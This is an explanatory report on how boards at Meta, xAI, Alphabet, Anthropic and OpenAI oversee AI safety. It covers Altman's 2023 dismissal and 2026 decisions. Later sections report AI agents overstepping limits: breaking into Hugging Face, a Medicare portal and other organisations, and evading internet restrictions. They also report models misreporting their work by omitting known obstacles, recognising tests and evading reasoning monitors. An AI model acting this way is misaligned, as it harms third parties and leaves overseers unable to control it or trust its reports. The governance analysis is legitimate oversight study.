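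Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive, chairs its board and holds about 61% of the votes. Meta's directors can legally refuse a release he wants, or even dismiss him as chief executive. But under Delaware law, a shareholder with most of the votes can usually remove directors without giving a reason, so Zuckerberg could probably remove any director who voted against him.

Shareholders can raise safety concerns at Meta's annual meeting, but they can't win a vote that Mark Zuckerberg opposes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise the issue at its meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Nobody can tell whether a more independent board would have avoided that payment, but the case shows that a controlling founder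 can hold off criticism for years without solving the underlying problem.

xAI's directors matter less than they used to because the company is now part of SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive. Its stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power with him, as The Straits Times notes. xAI started in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by the following year. SpaceX's board also has to oversee rockets and satellites, which leaves less time for Grok, xAI's main model.

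Texas law also makes SpaceX's directors harder to sue. Since 2025, the state has let listed companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, that could mean $30 billion of stock, while in Delaware a shareholder needs only one share.

### Who decides under their safety frameworks

The published frameworks of Google, Meta and xAI leave safety decisions to managers. California requires such frameworks to describe how a developer governs its safety practices, but does not require them to give the board a role.

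| Company | Who controls the election of directors | Board committee closest to AI risk | Who decides under the safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The LTBT for four seats, with a limit on one, and the founders for three | Safety and risk committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin together | Audit and Compliance Committee | Internal safety and compliance councils |
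| Meta | Zuckerberg | Audit & Risk Oversight Committee | Senior company leaders |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | None named in xAI's framework | Managers responsible for particular risks |

Under the September 2025 version of Google's framework, internal councils review the plan for dealing with a model that nears a dangerous level of capability. Google must make a written case that the risks are acceptable before it releases the model. It must also do so for some large internal uses, a decision that boards rarely see. The councils include people from outside the team that built the model, but all of them work for Google.

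In 2024 the investment firm Trillium proposed giving Alphabet's directors a clearer role by adding AI to the written duties of their Audit and Compliance Committee. The board opposed the idea, and shareholders voted it down. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together held more than half the votes, could have passed it on their own.

Under its first framework, from February 2025, Meta wouldn't release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack until the company had reduced the risk. It would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable such an attack. Senior leaders judged whether a model fitted either description, so a director could easily have understood the rules without being able to tell whether managers had applied them properly.

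xAI took a different approach in August 2025 by setting numerical limits. For example, its model had to answer fewer than one in 20 dangerous requests on a test about weapons and other restricted subjects. On a test of honesty, it had to lie less than half the time. A director without technical training can check a result against a number, which is an advantage over Meta's rule. But somebody still has to ask why lying 49% of the time should count as acceptable, and the framework didn't give that job to the board.

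Under the White House Accord, Google, Meta and xAI should each have, or be setting up, an independent board committee to oversee safety controls. At Meta and SpaceX, the committee's members would owe their seats to the chief executive whose company they were overseeing.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded twelve developers' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria taken from older safety-critical industries. Its criteria for governance included whether:

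- somebody clearly owned each risk, with a set procedure for deciding whether to go ahead;
- a risk officer or other group could challenge the managers' decisions;
- a board committee oversaw decisions about risk;
- internal and external auditors checked the work;
- staff could speak up about problems.

The overall scores, which also covered how companies identify, measure and reduce risks, ranged from 8% to 35%, with Anthropic the highest. SaferAI estimated that a company could score 52% by copying the best practices already in the various frameworks. Anthropic received its score before version 3.0 of its framework removed its pledge to pause.

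SaferAI graded what companies had published, so a board with a low score may still be active. An Alphabet committee that questioned engineers every month would have earned no credit if the framework didn't mention it, and a company's score could have risen because it described a committee that did no work.

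## Why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman, and why did he return?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 because four of its six directors had concluded that they couldn't rely on what he told them. He returned within days because almost all of OpenAI's staff had threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the directors never gave them a convincing reason to stay.

Altman's dismissal is the clearest case of a frontier AI developer's board withdrawing its trust in its chief executive. Until then, OpenAI's directors had mostly relied on Altman to tell them what they needed to know. They weren't trying to stop a particular dangerous model when they dismissed him.

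### The board and its job

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, who researched AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The three outsiders needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman.

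The directors governed a nonprofit that controlled the business. TIME notes that they had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, and that Altman had helped design this structure. Their job was to make sure the company kept to its mission, which they couldn't do without knowing what the company was doing.

The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Two days later, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), the board added that his lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Neither statement gave an example, but the former directors have since accused Altman of both lying and withholding information.

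### What the former directors say Altman kept from them

The examples came later, mostly from Toner. She described several on a podcast in May 2024, then testified in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

Helen Toner's best-known complaint is that the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). At the OpenAI trial, she said this hadn't surprised her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company (The Verge, 2026). Shivon Zilis, also a director when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'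 distrust*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she had reasons to side with him.

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied to Toner in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. On that account, Altman had no major release to report. He may well have seen it that way at the time, but the episode shows the risk of letting a chief executive decide what counts as routine. Nobody has pointed to a rule that Altman broke, and the board could have protected itself by requiring notice of every public launch.

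A second complaint concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other AI companies. Toner says Altman didn't tell the board that he owned the fund, while claiming to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. OpenAI has said that his ownership was temporary and that he had no personal stake in the fund's profits. He gave up control of the fund in 2024. Even if OpenAI is right and Altman gained nothing from the omission, directors need to know about such a holding to decide which of them are independent.

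The third complaint matters most for safety decisions. Toner says Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. The journalist Keach Hagey described one such occasion in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025. Hagey reported that in late 2022 Altman told directors a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that Toner asked for proof and found it had approved only one.

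Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made a similar claim. She testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Altman was speaking to an executive rather than to the directors, but if Murati had believed him, any report she gave them about that model's approval would have been wrong too.

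Altman's public answer to these accusations has been fairly general. When asked at the trial about testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, he disagreed with it and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found him highly forthcoming over six months of almost daily contact with the company. Their experience is some evidence of his openness, but a chief executive whom one board has just dismissed has an unusually strong reason to be open with the next.

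The last dispute was about Toner herself. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that criticised the hype around ChatGPT and praised Anthropic for delaying its own chatbot. The Decoder reports allegations that Altman then met directors one at a time to get her removed, and misrepresented to some of them what others had said. He had a real grievance, since a director had publicly praised a competitor at OpenAI's expense. Sutskever also thought the paper was close to inappropriate and at one point supported her removal. Altman has said he believed a director was harming the company, but that he should have handled the matter with more grace.

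Directors didn't need to understand AI to check the claims about Toner's removal or the three GPT-4 approvals. They could check the first by comparing what Altman had told each of them, and Toner only had to ask for a document to check the second.

### Where the evidence came from

Much of the directors' evidence came from two of Altman's senior colleagues. Toner testified that a starting point for the dismissal was when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. The outside directors then asked him for supporting material, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

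Sutskever said in a sworn deposition in October 2025 that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. He sent it only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions if he learned of them. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had thought it impossible until several directors left in 2023 and Altman no longer had an obviously friendly majority.

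The memo gave the directors information that Altman couldn't filter, but neither they nor Sutskever appear to have checked it properly. Under questioning, Sutskever said he had never spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, including the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported in the dispute over the safety board. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board's review, or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had believed Murati, and asking the others "didn't occur to me," he said. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

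Murati, the main source, gave evidence that helped bring about Altman's dismissal, but Khaleej Times reported that she wanted him to stay as chief executive. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another, and that he sometimes deceived her. She also called her concerns "completely management related", though her testimony about the safety board makes it hard to accept that all of them were. Still, before acting, the directors could have asked her directly whether they should dismiss him and whether she would defend the decision in public.

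### What the law firm found

Altman's return came with an agreement to investigate what had happened. On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, made up of Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not a full report. According to the summary:

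- a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal, and the board's announcement accurately described its reasons;
- the directors weren't acting on worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners;
- the board acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns;
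- the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The committee concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI, and Altman rejoined the board. OODA Loop (2024) reported that Taylor also said the former directors had acted in good faith and hadn't foreseen the instability that followed.

Both sides can cite these findings. Taylor and Summers used the second to argue that Altman's dismissal was not about safety. It is strong evidence against the popular theory that the directors had learned of an alarming breakthrough and wanted to stop it. But it is compatible with Toner's account, because directors can stop trusting what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without believing that any product is dangerous. Toner later told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that she had voted to dismiss Altman because the board couldn't do its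 job without trusting him and wasn't getting the information it needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing.

The summary doesn't resolve whether Altman misled anyone. WilmerHale found that the board had given its true reasons, which doesn't establish that those reasons were correct. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" also leaves open whether the dismissal was reasonable, since a board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive whose conduct doesn't require it. WilmerHale accepted that OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss him.

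Taylor and Summers got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had lied would have restarted the crisis. Their position is a reason to want the full report, but it isn't evidence that they influenced the result. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and then regretted it, said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

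### What the trial settled

The trial of *Musk v. Altman* produced more public evidence about the dismissal than the WilmerHale review had, but no ruling on who was right. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose and wanted the court to remove them. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit structure, and Bloomberg Law reported that the case was going to appeal with its core claims untested.

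Even a verdict for Musk wouldn't have settled whether Altman deceived his directors in 2023, because that question was only background to the claims about OpenAI's purpose. The trial did, however, put the witnesses under oath and let OpenAI's lawyers question Sutskever about his sources.

Several of these witnesses had something at stake. Murati runs a competing AI company, and Sutskever founded another but still has a financial interest in OpenAI. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. Sutskever's testimony against Altman is harder to dismiss as self-interested than Murati's, because damage to OpenAI would cost him money.

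### How the dismissal came apart

The board's decision lasted less than a week:

1. On Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced it on Friday and took Brockman off the board, and he resigned from the company.
2. Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house in San Francisco, where he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. In one call the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, and he reportedly said that he couldn't change his personality. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, takes these details from a *New Yorker* investigation and adds that Altman doesn't remember saying this but doesn't deny it.
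3. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. During the weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have run OpenAI, according to Sutskever, but the talks ended almost at once.
4. On Sunday the board repeated that it stood by its decision and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.
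5. By Monday, Microsoft had announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed too.
6. On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on with Taylor and Summers.

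Staff had reasons to sign the letter other than trust in Altman, so its 750 signatures don't show how many people trusted him. Many had shares that would have lost much of their value if OpenAI collapsed. Sutskever testified that he signed to try to save the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed because she expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and thought Microsoft would care less about safety.

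The board explained so little about the dismissal that people with doubts about Altman found it easier to side with him. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity" about what Altman had failed to disclose, and called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Murati pressed the directors for a fuller justification, but Hagey reported that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence had come from her.

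The directors were counting on Murati to reassure the staff, but she was waiting for them to justify the decision first. Field reported Toner's testimony that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner may be right about Murati's influence, but the directors had made Murati central to their plan without making sure that she supported it.

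### Could the board have made the dismissal stick?

A board's power to dismiss its chief executive is supposed to work mainly as a threat that gives the chief executive a reason to keep the directors informed. But directors will carry out the threat only if they expect dismissal to do less damage than leaving the chief executive in place.

OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion when the board dismissed Altman. Suppose the directors had thought that dismissing him had a 50% chance of destroying the company, and had counted that as an $80 billion loss. The expected cost would have been $40 billion, so they should have dismissed him only to prevent something worse. No single omission on Toner's list was nearly that serious, and neither was leaving nine test runs off a slide, as happened with Heron. A chief executive who understood this could repeatedly withhold information from the board without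 much risk. Toner said that the dismissal followed "a pattern of behavior" rather than one event, as you would expect if no single event could justify the cost.

OpenAI's directors should have found it easier than most boards to carry out a threat to dismiss their chief executive, because they didn't have to protect shareholders' investment. When the executives said that destroying OpenAI would go against its mission, Toner replied, as Sutskever remembers it, that it could be consistent with the mission. Her answer shocked many people, but a board that would never accept losing the company can't credibly threaten to dismiss someone whose departure might destroy it. Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her during the crisis, which she called an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

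Microsoft's offer weakened the board's position even if the directors were willing to lose the company. If they had refused to reinstate Altman, he and most of the staff could have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would have controlled their work. The board would have destroyed OpenAI without stopping that work or removing Altman from it.

The other explanation is that this board prepared badly. WilmerHale's findings support it, and so does Sutskever, who said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. The directors could have hired a law firm before the dismissal instead of leaving that to their successors. The lawyers could have interviewed the people named in the memo and given the board two or three examples it could safely publish. The directors could also have agreed on a public statement with Murati, or chosen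 an interim chief executive who believed in the decision.

The directors could also have tried something milder first, such as requiring board approval for public launches or asking the safety board to send its approvals directly to them. Altman would have found it much harder to rally 750 people against a procedural rule. If he had then broken the rule, the directors would have had a reason for dismissing him that any employee could understand.

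In the example above, if better preparation had reduced the chance of collapse from 50% to 10%, the expected cost of dismissal would have fallen from $40 billion to $8 billion. Dismissal would still have been too drastic a response to small omissions, but it would have been justified for many more of the serious ones. Whether the threat of dismissal deters a chief executive therefore depends partly on how well the board has prepared to carry it out.

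The board could prepare only so much, because anyone it consulted might have told Altman, who showed that weekend how quickly he could organise support. A better explanation of the dismissal also wouldn't have changed what the staff stood to lose if the company fell apart. Poor preparation probably explains why the board lost so completely and so fast, but not why Microsoft and the staff had so much power over the outcome. A careful board might still have had to compromise.

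The dismissal changed some things. Altman returned without his board seat, which he regained in March 2024, and had to accept an investigation. The new board set up an anonymous hotline for staff and, later, the Safety and Security Committee. But removing him now would put far more money at risk. OpenAI was worth $852 billion by the time of the trial, so even a 10% chance of collapse would mean an expected loss of about $85 billion.

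In a November 2026 interview on the podcast *Decoder*, Toner said that she would "of course" vote the same way again, and that the directors had known it would be painful. On whether Altman could be trusted, she said that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, as Infobae reported. She and McCauley had written in *The Economist* in 2024 that companies' efforts to govern themselves would be unenforceable without outside oversight, especially when so much money was involved. Toner has since told SRF that AI companies should let independent auditors check whether they are doing what they claim.

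## What part did boards play in the safety decisions of 2026?

Executives announced nearly all the major safety decisions of 2026, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a board approved them first. The clearest exception is Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause, because the company's policy required the board's approval. Companies don't appear to have said when directors heard about most of the other decisions. The directors may still have played a large part, since boards usually keep their discussions private.

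Outsiders can at least check when a company learned of a problem, when it acted and who spoke for it. The two dates give some idea of whether managers had time to ask the board first.

### Who was in charge of safety at OpenAI?

Altman reportedly handed over direct oversight of OpenAI's safety work in March 2026. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, resigned during a reorganisation that brought the safety and research teams together. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report in *Wired*. Chen wrote that safety had become harder to coordinate because OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often.

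Changes like these matter to a board that relies on trust. OpenAI's directors chose Altman and can dismiss him, but they may not have chosen the people who took over the daily safety judgements, or know them well. Altman is still responsible for the results, but there is now at least one more person between him and the testers, and each extra person makes it more likely that a detail like Heron's nine runs won't reach him.

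Chen argued that the merger would give safety staff an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. He may be right, since testers who join a project late have little time to find problems. But one executive now answers for both research and safety. Under the EU Code, which OpenAI signed, companies should have risks monitored by an executive who doesn't also run the work that creates them. OpenAI may have somebody else in that role, and its Safety Advisory Group includes leaders from other departments. A board member could check by asking who can object to a launch without Glaese's agreement.

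In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to prevent it. OpenAI denied this, but the newspaper hasn't withdrawn its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) gives both accounts, which agree that senior researchers now lead the work on separate dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI says these researchers all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

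The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin, who admits that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, worried that no single team had a full view of the risks any more. That would matter to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) if two specialists each missed a danger that spanned their areas, such as a model that can both break into networks and speed up research on its successor. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still combine the specialists' findings. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether it consulted the committee about the change.

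### The Hugging Face breach and the August pauses

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Until then, managers couldn't tell directors that the company's agents were involved.

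Staff knew about some of the earlier warning signs. Agents had crashed an internal server three days before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the attack began four days after the tests resumed. The decision to resume was probably the last one a director could have changed in time, and only if someone had called the director in the three days between the crash and the decision.

In August OpenAI made a series of decisions in response to the attack and to early evidence about Astra, its next flagship model:

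- On 7 August it announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that it was pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
- On 18 August it said it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks. It was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.
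- On 28 August it restarted its largest training run but kept some smaller experiments on hold, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.
- By 1 September it had deactivated an unreleased model that played a key part in the attack, Fortune (2026) reported.

Executives and researchers spoke for the company throughout. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the August changes to Axios, while Glaese and Jain commented on the safeguards for Astra. Their statements don't show what the SSC did, and neither does Kolter's testimony about formal delays, because it dates from May.

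A chief executive should be able to pause work without asking anyone, so it matters little if the committee heard about the pauses afterwards. Restarting the largest run was different, because OpenAI had time to ask the committee first. Whether it should have asked depends on a contract that isn't public. If the committee's approval right covers training, OpenAI should have asked before 28 August, but if it covers only releases, Altman could have restarted the run on his own.

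OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This claim is based on OpenAI's own retrospective test, which isn't independent evidence. If the claim is true, the models were more dangerous inside the company than in customers' hands, and a committee that looks mainly at releases would have reviewed the better-protected version.

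### The release of Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI's executives confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. OpenAI released it two days later with limits on its most powerful hacking abilities.

The SSC very probably saw evidence about Astra before the release. OpenAI's leadership briefs the committee on major releases, and Kolter's testimony suggests that flagship models normally get a final review before release. Astra was also OpenAI's most obvious candidate yet for such a review. The company doesn't appear to have said whether the committee approved the plan as it stood or asked for changes.

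The committee's influence would have depended on when it got involved. OpenAI gave its first public warning about Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before the release. If members had started work then, they could have asked for more tests and seen the results before the release. If they had first received a full assessment on 1 September, they would have had two days left, with the launch already planned.

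OpenAI's decision to restrict Astra shows that a board has more choices than releasing a model or holding it back. Glaese said the extra security measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", and OpenAI accepted that the limits would also hinder some people defending networks. Directors need experts to tell them how well a restriction works, but they need much less expertise to decide how much inconvenience to accept in return for a lower risk to outsiders. They do need someone to show them the options, and Heron's directors saw only one.

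### What Paul Christiano expects to do

Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC six days after Astra's release. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he joined because he thinks AI could soon speed up AI research so much that people permanently lose control of the resulting systems. He puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, though he describes these numbers as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model.

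He hopes to give the committee "expertise and assistance", and says that by joining he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He doesn't think OpenAI or the industry is on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thinks developers could help by strengthening safeguards, slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about their risks. He was encouraged that the other committee members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders took the problem seriously.

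Christiano doesn't say in his statement what he would vote to stop. He puts the risk of losing control at 15%, so one might expect him to block something eventually, but he could also decide that he does more good by improving a release than by opposing it. He asks the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a sensible standard, but the committee's confidentiality makes it hard to apply to his own work. If OpenAI delays a model next year, outsiders may not know whether he had any part in the decision.

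He can still speak publicly about the general danger, and did so on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November, according to Zvi. This gives him some influence that doesn't depend on winning a committee vote. He would find it harder to speak out about a particular model, because most of what he knew about it would be confidential.

### The Medicare portal

In another incident, in June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. OpenAI knew about this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September.

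The delay was therefore between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A board that meets eight times a year meets about once every 45 days, so it might have had no scheduled meeting in that time. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told OpenAI's directors between meetings.

OpenAI has been reviewing several months of its agents' activity and notifying the organisations affected, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). There is a fair case for taking some time, since a company that sends a warning before it understands what happened may get important facts wrong. But an early warning would have let the government check its own systems, and OpenAI could have corrected the details later.

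Directors can oversee this kind of decision without understanding AI. They could require managers to notify an affected organisation within, say, five days of learning about an intrusion, and to get a director's agreement before waiting any longer. Managers would then at least have to explain a delay while it was happening.

### One model shelved and the next released

In late September OpenAI paused training its most capable models again. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around internet restrictions during a training run. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in its extra safeguards, without specifying who had to be confident. By mid-November it had resumed training with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

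OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said who made the final decision or whether the SSC took part.

The committee could have influenced this decision without voting on it, if managers withdrew the model because they expected a refusal. But OpenAI's managers could equally have withdrawn a disappointing product for commercial as well as safety reasons, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

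OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, along with a smaller model called Sol. Astra was again at the Critical level for cyberattacks and was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

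The system card also contains findings that a safety committee should want to discuss. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, the new version:

- more often left out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work, as Sol did too;
- showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested;
- was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

The first finding resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 seven weeks earlier. But it compares the released model with GPT-6, and GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, so it doesn't show that the company released a model with the same problem. A director who had seen results for all three versions could have asked how much the fault had been reduced and how much reduction was enough. The second finding is a real example of the difficulty with Heron's nine abandoned runs.

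This was OpenAI's first flagship release after Christiano joined the committee. He and Kolter could understand these findings without help from managers, so the committee's approval would be stronger evidence that the release was safe than approval by a board without such members. But outsiders could not use the approval as evidence unless OpenAI disclosed whether the committee gave it and on what conditions.

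### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The company found the evidence after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Up to four months had passed since the first break-in, and it isn't clear that anyone senior at Anthropic knew during that time.

If Anthropic's managers didn't know, better reporting to the board wouldn't have helped. Directors at both companies could first have asked whether anyone would notice if a test went wrong. They could also have asked staff to stage a harmless escape and time how long the monitoring took to catch it. The result would be a number of hours or days, which any director can understand.

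On 31 August Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. It no longer had a pledge that might have required this. Anthropic's board was still evenly split, so Amodei's casting vote would have broken any tie over a pause. Nothing public suggests that the directors disagreed.

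Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg mentioned the delay on 15 September while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. Meta had also reported an incident similar to OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

The public doesn't know whether Meta's directors discussed the Muse delay. Their approval would probably show little anyway, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. A better test would be a case in which the directors wanted a delay and he didn't, but no such case is known.

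### The autumn's disputes over outside scrutiny

In December 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued that recent conduct at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind deserved much harsher public criticism. Disputes at these companies were partly about who should be able to see or stop dangerous work, and none of the three boards appears to have publicly explained its part in them.

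Wiblin complained that Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law on AI. By his account, the leaked text would let the federal government stop a training run only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that a catastrophe was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. He thought the draft was also meant to stop states from halting dangerous models, although the relevant clause wasn't properly connected to the rest of the text.

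He accepts that Anthropic had reason not to give a hostile administration wide powers. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. The draft would have limited who could overrule a developer whose board had failed to act, so Anthropic's directors had a strong reason to read it before anyone outside the company did, even though lobbying isn't a safety decision in the usual sense.

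The dispute at OpenAI was over its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. Wiblin thought the reasons were probably a pretext, partly because OpenAI gave each researcher a different one. A *Wall Street Journal* report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, only partly supports the claim that the reasons differed. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI objected to how they had communicated with outsiders and cited their use of disappearing messages. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked for that access to be removed nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

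OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. It also referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company hasn't published its evidence. Wiblin's suspicion is reasonable, but the available facts don't prove it.

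Before his dismissal, Balesni had discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. This is one of the few known cases of a researcher taking a safety concern to a director while the company could still act on it.

*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that on 8 October the three sent a letter to the SSC and others, urging OpenAI to keep working with outside safety groups. OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly the next day. The committee may have answered privately or looked into the dismissals. It could review the dismissals without technical knowledge by comparing the investigators' evidence with the written policy and with how OpenAI had treated other staff who broke it. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns.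 If they are, the committee will hear less from its most useful informants, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

Google DeepMind also faced a dispute over what its staff could say. Some British contracts barred researchers from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*. On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. Google later removed the lifelong restriction for new employees but didn't change existing contracts. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, said he had formally complained about the clause in September and nothing had happened. Alphabet's directors are not known to have been involved, although a former employee's public warning might be one of the few ways they would learn of a problem that managers had played down.

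### Which decisions reach a board first?

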